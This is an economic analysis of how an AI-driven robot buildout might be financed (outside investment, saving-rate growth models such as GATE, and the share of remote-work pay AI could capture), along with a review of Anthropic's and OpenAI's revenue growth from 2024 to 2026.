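Outside investors and governments could fund the buildout even if F, the money that developers themselves spend on robots each year, were small, so developers' revenue may be the wrong thing to measure. New companies usually fund their first factory by selling shares or borrowing rather than from past profits, because someone expects the factory to earn more than it costs. If robots paid for themselves as quickly as Shulman estimates, investors with no stake in any AI developer would want to own them, and governments might want them for military reasons.

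### Binder's investment boom

Binder asks what would happen if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today, before anyone had built the factories to use it. He expects robot manufacturing to become an industry comparable to car manufacturing. He argues that an automated factory would cost little more than an ordinary one and need no workers, so "capital would flood in."

Investors would then outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. On Shulman's figures, a robot would still pay for itself in six to nine months if competition tripled its price. A bakery whose new oven takes five years to pay for itself could not afford a similar increase, so it would put off the purchase. The metalworkers and electricians would go to the robot factory instead.

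Binder therefore expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. The boom would use resources that would otherwise have gone to consumption or to replacing worn-out equipment. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and he thinks more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

Binder's growth estimates come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Using American tables for 402 industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it produced. For the transition he uses a simpler version with 71 sectors, in which an imaginary planner, who never has to raise money, divides each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. The large inflow of capital is a reasonable prediction, but his model assumes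 that the resources will move and leaves out who would finance them.

Binder argues that competition between countries means some government would always permit the robots. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including production of weapons. This competition also gives governments a reason to pay for the robots, even when private investors think the returns are too uncertain.

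### Growth and the saving rate

Economists usually assume that investment comes out of the whole economy's output, whoever earns it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply this to an economy in which AI can replace human workers. Output depends on the number of workers, human or AI, and on the stock of other capital, such as buildings and machines. People save part of the output, and their savings pay for more AI workers and more capital. The economy eventually grows by more than 30% a year if

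**c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000**

Here c is the cost, in computing and electricity, of an AI system that does as much work as one person. The saving rate, s, is the share of output that people invest instead of consuming. The $150,000 is based on the productivity of the American economy in 2019. The exponent comes from the assumption that adding 1% more workers raises output by 0.7%.

A third quantity, f, is the fraction of investment that goes to AI workers. It doesn't appear in the condition because Erdil and Besiroglu set it to 0.7, the value that gives the fastest growth. With a saving rate of 20% and AI workers at $15,000 each, the economy grows by 30% a year if f is 0.7, but by only about 11% if f is 0.1.

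The $15,000 is Erdil and Besiroglu's rough estimate, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess at how much computation the human brain performs. Saving rates in much of the world are already high enough to meet the condition at that cost. The table is based on 2025 saving rates from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) and the assumption that every region is as productive as the United States.

| Region | Saving rate | Highest cost of an AI worker that allows 30% growth | Growth if an AI worker costs $15,000 |
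|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.8% | about $12,000 | 25% a year |
| World | 26.1% | about $22,000 | 39% a year |
| Emerging and developing Asia | 38.9% | about $39,000 | 59% a year |

The United States invests 21.4% of its output, more than it saves, because foreigners supply the difference. At that rate the model gives growth of 32%, so foreign money alone would be enough to put the country above the threshold.

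This calculation does not include developers' revenue. Growth would be the same even if developers only broke even, as long as somebody saved and invested the gains from cheaper work. This is the strongest theoretical reason to consider sources of funding other than developers.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker, though. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, c rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Cheaper chips would lower c, and Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years. They also leave out the cost of robots. Adding a $30,000 robot for every AI worker would raise the necessary saving rate from 20% to about 43%, more than any region in the table saves. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people, the necessary rate would be about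 29%, slightly above the world average.

Delays also reduce growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth could fall from 30% to 18–19% if investment takes a few years to turn into working equipment. That would still be extraordinary, but the model assumes AI can already do every job, and it offers little evidence about who would pay for the first million robots.

### How GATE pays for AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, covers the years before full automation. In GATE, the economy moves resources out of conventional capital and into chip factories, data centres and research before AI produces much of value, because the expected gains from automation are so large. Spending on compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model.

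The planner in GATE divides each year's output among consumption, AI and other capital to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The reason is that workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, so if full automation were worth even half of that, bringing it forward by one year would be worth $25 trillion.

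Total world investment in 2025 was about $30.5 trillion, based on the IMF's figures for output and investment. GATE's planner would have spent the equivalent of four-fifths of that on AI alone.

Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors spend so much less on AI than the planner in the GATE model. They first assumed that companies receive only part of the benefit of their research, which barely changed the model's initial investment. They then also had the planner expect a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together these changes lowered AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or special taxes, or doubt that tasks requiring robots will be cheap to automate. They admit they can't identify the main cause and that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see.

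GATE is therefore better evidence about how much would be worth spending than about how much anyone will spend. According to the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), the model has no competing firms, prices or interest rates, so it can't show whether a lender would finance a particular factory. It also leaves out the cost of building robots, because its AI systems can do physical work without bodies.

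### World investment compared with developers' revenue

Even without GATE's enormous sums, the pool of outside money is far larger than Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. The IMF projects that the world will invest 25.9% of its output in 2026, or about $32.7 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI told investors in September that its own was about $50 billion. The two total about $131 billion, or 0.4% of that projected investment.

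The difference is even larger for money that could go to robots. With the margin and reinvestment share from the earlier example, $131 billion of revenue would provide about $10 billion a year for robots. Investors could provide $327 billion by redirecting 1% of what the world already invests, more than twice the $150 billion in that example.

Denain and Rivière assume that capital would hardly limit a robot boom. Making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year, at $30,000 to $100,000 each, would cost between $150 billion and $1 trillion, or roughly 0.5% to 3% of world investment. A shift of that size seems possible within a few years if investors are convinced.

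However, not all of the $32.7 trillion could be redirected to robots. It includes houses, roads and power stations, and much of it only replaces what has worn out. Robot investors would have to persuade savers to give up other investments or households to consume less, and both would probably require higher returns. They could easily offer those returns if payback took months, but if it took five or ten years, they would have to compete with every other project.

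### What investors have paid for so far

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026. The share price of $83 was above the initial range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). Investors bought despite growing concern about an AI bubble (Ruwitch, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*, 2026). Anthropic also expected to raise $26 billion privately from Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies (Radar Digital, *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion*, 2026).

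Anthropic's public share sale alone raised more than twice the revenue the company had booked in the first nine months of the year. Its operations produced $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, and at that pace it would have needed about ten years to match the sale's proceeds. The sale gave investors a little over 5% of the company. AI 2027's idea that a developer could buy factories with a small part of its shares now looks fairly realistic, although OpenBrain, the fictional developer in that scenario, was worth nearly seven times as much as Anthropic.

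However, Anthropic's investors bought part of an AI business, and the company doesn't have to spend their money on robots. Some of them might prefer that it didn't, such as Nvidia, which gains directly when developers buy more compute. The sale is good evidence that investors will put very large sums into AI before it makes much profit, but only indirect evidence that they would do the same for robot factories.

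Robot makers need outside money more than AI developers do, because their sales are so small. Even at $100,000 each, the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would have brought in only $1.6 billion. No company's share of that could pay for factories that make millions of robots. Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, can draw on its car business and its shareholders. A start-up such as Figure has to convince investors that a market will exist. Both companies need AI that can control their robots, but they don't need an AI developer's profits to fund the work.

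Bonds would suit some parts of the buildout better than others. A shareholder can accept years of losses in the hope of a large gain, but a lender receives only the agreed interest, so it wants to see where that money will come from. A developer that borrowed $100 billion at 6% would owe $6 billion a year in interest, about three-quarters of Anthropic's cash from operations at its pace in the first half of 2026. A robot maker with hardly any sales would find borrowing harder, unless it could offer its buildings and machines as security or a government guaranteed the loan.

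Investors don't fund every developer so readily. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By the beginning of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

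OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations in the latest quarter. At that rate, $11 billion would cover less than three months of losses. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that investors disliked this spending and the company's opaque accounts. In September, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion lower than the figure from a month earlier. Shares across the AI industry were falling, partly because investors feared new regulation.

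Anthropic raised its record sum during the same downturn, so investors had not abandoned AI. They were distinguishing between companies, and revenue seems to have been one of their main criteria. Faisal notes that even Anthropic's valuation was well below the $2 trillion people had first expected.

### What money cannot buy quickly

If investors offered a trillion dollars for robot factories next year, they still could not buy machine tools that nobody had made. Binder thinks the whole economy would take several years to double its production, even with investors eager to pay. Until then, much of the extra money would go toward higher prices. If the price of a robot doubled, $150 billion would buy half as many robots, and the other half of the money would become profit for whoever already owned the scarce machines. Those profits would encourage suppliers to expand, but suppliers also need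 machines and builders.

*GATE* includes a formula for this kind of cost. To add an amount I of useful capital in a year to an existing stock K, the economy has to spend

**I + a × I² / (2K)**

where a, measured in years, indicates how hard it is to expand quickly. Suppose a is 2 and an industry has $100 billion of capital. Adding $10 billion in a year costs $11 billion, but adding $100 billion costs $200 billion, because the extra cost rises with the square of the expansion.

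GATE applies the formula to the whole economy's capital, where K is huge, but robot manufacturing starts from very little. With the same value of a, an industry with only $1 billion of capital would have to spend $110 billion to add $10 billion in a year. The formula probably overstates the spending needed in such a small industry, since robot makers can convert car factories and hire suppliers from other trades. Still, it suggests why modest funding that starts early could achieve more than a much larger sum that arrives late. Developers' revenue or patient government funding might therefore matter most in the years before outside investors become enthusiastic.

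### Why revenue still matters

Like OpenBrain's investors in AI 2027, Anthropic's shareholders are mostly paying for revenue it hasn't yet earned. If they want a return of 10% a year on its value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would eventually have to make $150 billion of profit a year, even with no further growth. At a margin of 30%, that requires $500 billion of revenue, about six times its run rate at the end of October. If the profits take several years to arrive, shareholders will want larger profits to make up for the wait.

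Outside funding lets a developer spend future revenue early, but it doesn't remove the need for that revenue. If customers adopt AI more slowly than investors expected, the developer loses income at the same time as its shares fall, so it has to give up a larger part of the company to raise the same sum. At Anthropic's valuation in November, raising $100 billion would take new shares equal to nearly 7% of the company. At half that valuation, it would take more than 13%.

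Investors in robot makers need robots to earn money from physical work. An AI developer's revenue matters to them mainly as a sign of what AI can do, so if that revenue is low, they need to know why. If developers earn little because competition has made capable AI very cheap, a robot's controller will be cheap too, and robots become a better investment. If they earn little because AI can't do the work reliably, investors have good reason to doubt that it can run a factory.

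## How much of the pay for remote work could become AI revenue

AI developers' revenue is W × a × p, where W is the yearly pay for remote work, a is the share of that work AI takes over, and p is developers' revenue per dollar of pay replaced. Public statistics and two studies of American jobs are enough to estimate W roughly. There is much less evidence about p, which depends on how cheap AI becomes and how much more of it people then buy.

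### Pay for remote work

The IMF projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimates that workers receive about 52% of it, which would be $65.7 trillion. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure includes employers' social contributions and self-employed people's earnings from their own labour. That may be partly why the result is higher than the $50 trillion Potlogea and Ho used.

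*Global power shift* (2025) reports an IMF forecast that US GDP will be $31.8 trillion in 2026. If American workers receive 55% of that, a round figure slightly above the world average, they will earn about $17.5 trillion.

Early in the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020) produced the best-known estimate of how much of this work people could do remotely. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, they concluded that people could do 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. They used O*NET, a database of nearly 1,000 occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and ruled out any occupation that met at least one of 15 conditions, for example that most workers are outdoors every day or that operating vehicles is very important. They counted everything else as possible from home, including the jobs of 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers. Leaving out teachers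 would lower the 37% by about six percentage points. They call their estimate an upper bound, because it ignores conditions that merely make working from home difficult.

Epoch AI used the same database to study what would happen if AI automated remote work but not physical work. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to classify individual tasks, rather than whole occupations, based on their descriptions. A task counted as remote if a person could do it from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote, and Epoch AI checked a small random sample of the labels by hand.

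Few occupations consist mainly of tasks that can be done remotely. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were in 18%. A hospital manager, for instance, can write a budget at home but has to be on site to deal with a broken lift.

The gap between 13% and 37% may reflect the different purposes of the two studies. Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue during an emergency, when schools accepted video lessons and doctors saw patients by phone, while Epoch AI was interested in which tasks an AI agent with a computer might soon take over. Epoch AI's stricter standard seems better for estimating AI revenue, since an employer choosing between a person and an AI system usually doesn't have to accept worse service.

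Epoch AI's 34% seems to count every task equally, regardless of how much time it takes or how well it pays. Remote tasks would account for about 42% of pay if they are better paid to the same degree as Dingel and Neiman's remote jobs.

Dingel and Neiman found that in countries with less than a third of America's output per person, the share of jobs that people can do from home may be only half as large as in America. The table's world figures therefore assume that the remote share of pay in these countries is half the American share, and that these countries account for 40% of the world's labour income.

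| What counts as remote | Share of US pay | US pay | World pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs whose five most important tasks are all remote (Epoch AI) | 13% | $2.3 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| All remote tasks, whatever the job (Epoch AI) | 34% | $5.9 trillion | $17.9 trillion |
| Jobs people could do from home (Dingel and Neiman) | 46% | $8.0 trillion | $24.2 trillion |

The first two rows are rougher than the third because they use shares of occupations and tasks in place of shares of pay. The middle estimate of $17.9 trillion is close to the $20 trillion in the earlier example. Even the highest estimate is below the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly planned to present to investors. That market presumably includes work that people can't do remotely or that nobody does yet.

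Automated tasks are also harder to turn into revenue than automated jobs. If AI can do a third of a nurse's tasks, the hospital still needs the nurse. The hospital saves money only if it reorganises its wards so that two nurses can do the work of three, which could take years.

### Elasticity of substitution

If remote work became ten times cheaper, employers would buy more of it, but their total spending on it could rise or fall. Which happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to on-site work, employers use about σ% more remote work for each unit of on-site work.

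Suppose a firm with a $100 budget pays $34 for remote work and $66 for on-site work. The price of remote work then falls by 90%, while the firm's budget and the price of on-site work stay the same.

| σ | Remote work per unit of on-site work | Spending on remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $14 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $34 |
| 2 | 100 times as much | $84 |

When an industry becomes more productive, its share of the economy can shrink or grow, and Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Farming became vastly more productive, but people can eat only so much, so farming now makes up just 1–2% of American output. When machines made cloth cheap in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, people bought so much more of it that the textile industry's share of the economy grew.

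### What the pandemic can show about automation

Epoch AI's study estimates σ using the pandemic as a natural experiment, because about a third of American workers suddenly began working from home in 2020. If remote work were a poor substitute for work in person, output should have collapsed, but it fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. That was less than many economists had expected, and much of the fall could be due to the millions of people who stopped working altogether. Fitting a model to these data gives a σ of 12.9, though Epoch AI warns against taking the exact number seriously.

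Epoch AI also looked at estimates of σ for comparable pairs. One is skilled and unskilled labour, which is comparable because remote jobs tend to require more education. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put σ for this pair between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. For a pessimistic case, Epoch AI used food and other goods, where σ is about 0.5 because other goods are poor substitutes for food.

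The study then calculates output with a standard formula:

**Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)**

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of other work and A is general productivity. The weight α is 0.34, the share of tasks that GPT-4o labelled as remote. Epoch AI multiplies R by 100 to 1,000 and assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. Output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. Over a decade, that would be growth of more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. Epoch AI considers the second case more likely.

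The assumption about how many displaced workers find other jobs matters most in the pessimistic case. There, a hundredfold increase in remote work raises output by about 50% if none do, 90% if half do and 130% if all do.

The main objection is that remote work didn't replace on-site work during the pandemic. People working from home did largely the same tasks as before, while nurses, drivers and warehouse staff continued to work in person. The fact that accountants could work from home may show that accounting was always remote work, but it is little evidence of whether a hundred more accountants could make up for a missing electrician. Those accountants also had years of knowledge of their firms and colleagues, which an AI system might lack. Output statistics may also have missed a decline in quality, as Epoch AI acknowledges for medical appointments by phone.

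Epoch AI recognises that the economy may have coped because many more tasks were suitable for remote work than people had thought, not because σ is high. It replies that automation would have a very large effect either way. That is true, but if 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, a hundredfold increase in remote work would raise output only about fourfold, compared with tenfold or more in the optimistic case. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman had warned against using their figures to estimate output, because jobs that people can do at home probably depend heavily on jobs that they can't.

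These output gains also require an enormous amount of computing. Epoch AI calculates that ten billion digital workers would need the equivalent of about 250 million H100 chips, or one chip for every 40 workers. Shulman's comparison with the human brain suggests about one chip per worker, or ten billion chips. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that, at the upper bound, nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. The hundredfold increase would therefore probably come later than the period in which developers would be paying for the first robots.

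Fast growth from automated remote work could come with either very low or very high revenue for AI developers. In the pessimistic case, output nearly doubles, but remote work becomes so plentiful that an extra hour of it adds very little. If each hour sells for what one more hour would add to output, total spending on remote work falls to less than 4% of its earlier level. With a σ of 10, the same calculation gives a roughly ninetyfold rise in spending.

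### From pay replaced to revenue

When AI takes over a job, the developer receives the price of the AI, not the salary. The capture share can be written as

**p = q × g**

where q is the price of AI as a fraction of the pay for the same work, and g is the amount of work AI does compared with the amount people used to do. If AI does exactly the same work as before, g is 1 and the capture share equals the price.

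Suppose AI takes over work that now costs $9 trillion a year, about half of the middle estimate for remote pay. If developers charged a tenth of the wage, they would receive $900 billion a year for the same amount of work. They would receive the full $9 trillion only if customers bought ten times as much work, or 20 times as much at a twentieth of the wage.

Tenfold growth is easier to imagine for some kinds of work than others. A company needs only one set of accounts, however cheap bookkeeping becomes, although some small traders who now do their own books might pay for help. But a company might run ten times as many tests on its software or investigate ten times as many possible drugs. AI developers could also sell services that hardly anyone buys today, such as a legal check of every outgoing email.

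Demirer and colleagues and the OpenRouter usage study measured how customers choosing among AI services respond to price. A firm deciding whether to replace an employee may respond quite differently, so these results don't settle how much of the pay for remote work could become AI revenue.

### How fast AI prices are falling

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another model could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about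 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Other estimates, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from threefold a year for one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold for certain levels of performance.

If the price of replacing a worker fell at Roodman and Bye's rate, an AI service that does a $60,000 job for $6,000 today would cost about $460 a year from now and $36 the year after. Usage would have to grow 13-fold every year to keep revenue from falling.

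Prices across the whole market have fallen more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to estimate what customers pay per token for a given level of capability. This price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the data are consistent with anything from 10% to 59%. It didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the fall on OpenRouter at about 70% a year. Zhu's estimate differs from Roodman and Bye's partly because they follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers models at all prices.

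Revenue depends mostly on whether customers keep the saving or spend it on a better model. Zhu found, as did Zhang and colleagues, that existing models rarely become much cheaper. Capability becomes cheaper mainly because developers release better models at similar prices. The average posted price of the models in Zhu's index even rose slightly. A customer who always buys the newest model may therefore pay about as much per token as before, and newer models may also use more tokens on a task. Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but had usable data on only a few of the cheapest models at each level of performance, so could have missed a fall.

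On OpenRouter, Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of programming use halves in about nine weeks as customers move to newer models, but its share of translation doesn't decline. This is further evidence that older models are already good enough for translation. Much office work might be similar, in which case AI could take over a large share of remote work and still bring in little revenue from it after a few years.

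So far, growth in usage has more than offset the falling price of AI capability. Weekly use of the OpenRouter marketplace grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, a nearly 14,000-fold increase. In the first year after a typical leading model's release, revenue across the marketplace grew about twelvefold, faster than the largest developers' revenue. OpenRouter mostly serves software makers who can easily switch models, so the wider market has probably responded less strongly to lower prices.

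### What AI costs per task and per worker

Direct comparisons between AI prices and human pay are still rare. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gave the same computer-based tasks to people and to AI agents. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% as much. A price of one-tenth of the wage is therefore realistic, and perhaps a little high.

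These averages cover all the tasks, not only those that the agents completed correctly. A person may also have to check the result, which makes AI less attractive to customers without adding to developers' revenue. If checking costs $5, the employer pays $7.39 for the task instead of $24.79, but the developer receives only $2.39 of that.

OpenAI's researchers show how much AI people might use when it supplements their work. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That is more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent growth in this usage.

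If 6.7 million people used AI at the median researcher's rate and paid for it, developers would receive $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's research organisation also ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, so the amount of work AI does can exceed the amount people do even before it replaces them. (An hour of agent time may of course achieve more or less than an hour of human time.)

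Few other employers are likely to spend this much soon. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and it expects better research to give it an advantage over rivals. An insurer has less reason to spend $600 a day on AI for each claims handler, because processing claims more thoroughly won't bring in proportionally more customers.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below are for all AI developers combined, at 2026 pay levels. Each is for a year in which AI has taken over the stated share of remote work, whenever that may be.

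| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for remote work (W) | $17.9 trillion | $17.9 trillion | $24.2 trillion |
| Share AI takes over (a) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Price of AI relative to pay (q) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Growth in the amount of work (g) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Capture share (p = q × g) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Yearly revenue | about $220 billion | about $1.8 trillion | about $9.7 trillion |

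The low estimate is less than twice the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which is roughly $131 billion. Using the narrowest definition of remote pay, $6.8 trillion, would reduce the estimate to about $85 billion, less than their current revenue. Some of that revenue comes from consumers and from work that AI adds instead of replacing, but the comparison suggests that combining the most pessimistic values gives too low an estimate.

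The high estimate requires AI to do most remote work and customers to buy five times as much of it, at a tenth of today's wages. Developers would receive about 40% of what employers now pay for remote work, and would need enough computing power to do four times as much remote work as people do today. The middle estimate also assumes that the price stays near a tenth of the wage. If the price fell to a hundredth and usage only doubled, revenue would be $180 billion.

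The capture share, p, changes the result most. Starting from the middle estimate, moving p from its low to its high value raises revenue from about $450 billion to $4.5 trillion. Moving a from 0.25 to 0.8 raises it from about $900 billion to $2.9 trillion, and moving from the narrowest to the widest definition of remote pay raises it from $680 billion to $2.4 trillion. Most of the range in p comes from g, the growth in the amount of work customers buy once AI makes it cheap.

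## How fast AI developers' revenue grew from 2024 to 2026

The middle estimate of $1.8 trillion a year is nearly fourteen times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in autumn 2026. Their combined revenue had already grown by a larger factor since the end of 2024, but by autumn their growth had slowed considerably, and OpenAI's had stopped for two months.

### Run rates since 2024

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital. It reached $1 billion by the end of 2024 and $9 billion by the end of 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives a figure for July 2025, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives one for February 2026. The July 2026 figure comes from an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Fewer figures are available for OpenAI,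 and most of those below come from You and Bye.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | about $6 billion (calculated) | about $7 billion (calculated) |
| July–August 2025 | $4 billion (July) | $13 billion (August) | about $17 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion (calculated) | $30 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | | |
| Early in the second quarter of 2026 | $30 billion | | |
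| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | | |
| July–August 2026 | over $65 billion (end of July) | over $40 billion (August) | $105 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | about $50 billion | about $121 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | about $50 billion | about $131 billion |
| 30 November 2026 | | about $50 billion | |

The calculated amounts follow from You and Bye's finding that the combined run rate tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, to $30 billion. The combined figure is a better guide to the industry than either company's own, because Anthropic was catching up with a larger rival and may have taken some of its customers.

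The two companies probably have about half of the market. The research group Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimated that revenue from all generative AI was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Google is the largest omission from the table. Ehsan reports that Google Cloud was growing by 103% a year in the autumn, but its revenue includes ordinary cloud services and the computing that Anthropic rents. Adding it to the table would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays Google part of what it receives from customers.

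### Growth since August

You and Bye's $105 billion adds Anthropic's run rate at the end of July to OpenAI's in August. The combined run rate for 31 October is about 25% higher. If that growth took the three months from 31 July, the annual pace was 2.4-fold. Anthropic has not published a figure for November. If its run rate did not grow that month, the 25% would be spread over four months, an annual pace of 1.9-fold. The two companies' combined run rate was therefore roughly doubling each year, or growing slightly faster, down from an annual pace of between eight- and ninefold in the first seven months of 2026.

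Growth over periods of a month or two is erratic. Anthropic's run rate rose by about 9% over August and September, then by 14% in October alone. If sustained for a year, the first pace would multiply revenue by 1.7 and the second by almost five.

### Anthropic's quarterly revenue

Booked revenue is a steadier measure of growth. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports exact figures for recent quarters from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files before selling shares in the United States. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* adds figures for the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

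| Quarter | Booked revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | at most $2.4 billion (calculated) | at most 76% |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | at least 95% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

*Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) gives a total of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, and the limit for that year's last quarter follows from this total.

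Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 in dollars as well as in percentage terms. It added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue, after adding $6.8 billion in the second quarter.

Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by more than four in a year, a much faster pace than that of the run rates. The two differ because a quarter's revenue reflects an average over three months. Anthropic's run rate climbed from about $30 billion early in the second quarter to perhaps $56 billion at the end of June, so the third quarter began well above the second quarter's average of $46 billion. Much of the 47% increase had therefore happened by 1 July. During the third quarter itself, the run rate rose by about one-fourth, equivalent to 2.6-fold a year.

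### Why growth slowed

Price cuts and contractual discounts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. Without the $600 million they took off revenue, growth in the third quarter would have been about 52%, still far below 144%. Mowshowitz puts more weight on the products. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's rival model Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, which includes the summer holidays.

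Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is close to saturation. Two facts count against this. Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice during the third quarter, which a company with too few customers would have little reason to do. Its run rate also recovered in October, as Mowshowitz had expected. But one good month is weak evidence, and Anthropic warns in its filing that its run rate will grow more slowly, possibly much more slowly.

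OpenAI's growth slowed later and more abruptly. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then barely changed in October and November. Insiders told the *Wall Street Journal* that existing customers had not increased their spending, and partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

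Some of this business probably went to competitors. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Google's newest model was gaining users and that Anthropic had won many business customers. Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October, while OpenAI's stayed the same. If OpenAI's customers moved to other developers, its flat revenue is weak evidence about whether the whole market is becoming saturated.

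### Why some reported run rates were higher

Press reports in the autumn sometimes gave higher run rates for both companies. One figure for OpenAI, from about August, was nearly $70 billion, which is hard to reconcile with You and Bye's figure of just over $40 billion for the same month. The higher figure also doesn't fit with 50% growth between the second and third quarters. At that growth rate, if the run rate was $50 billion in the third quarter, it would have been about $33 billion in the second.

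The difference may come from how companies calculate run rates. As Forlini explains, a company can use a quarter, a month or even a day of revenue, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune which method it uses. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over the year.

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year from subscriptions, and its latest month of usage fees comes to $2.5 billion. Multiplying that month by 12 and adding the subscriptions gives a run rate of $50 billion. If the company instead assumes usage will keep growing by 10% a month, it expects about $59 billion in usage fees over the next year, and its run rate becomes $79 billion. Both figures are based on the same current sales, but the second includes revenue from growth that may never happen.

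Based on 2025 figures, Anthropic's total revenue would also change by 7% or 8% depending on whether sales through cloud marketplaces are counted before or after the marketplaces take their fees.

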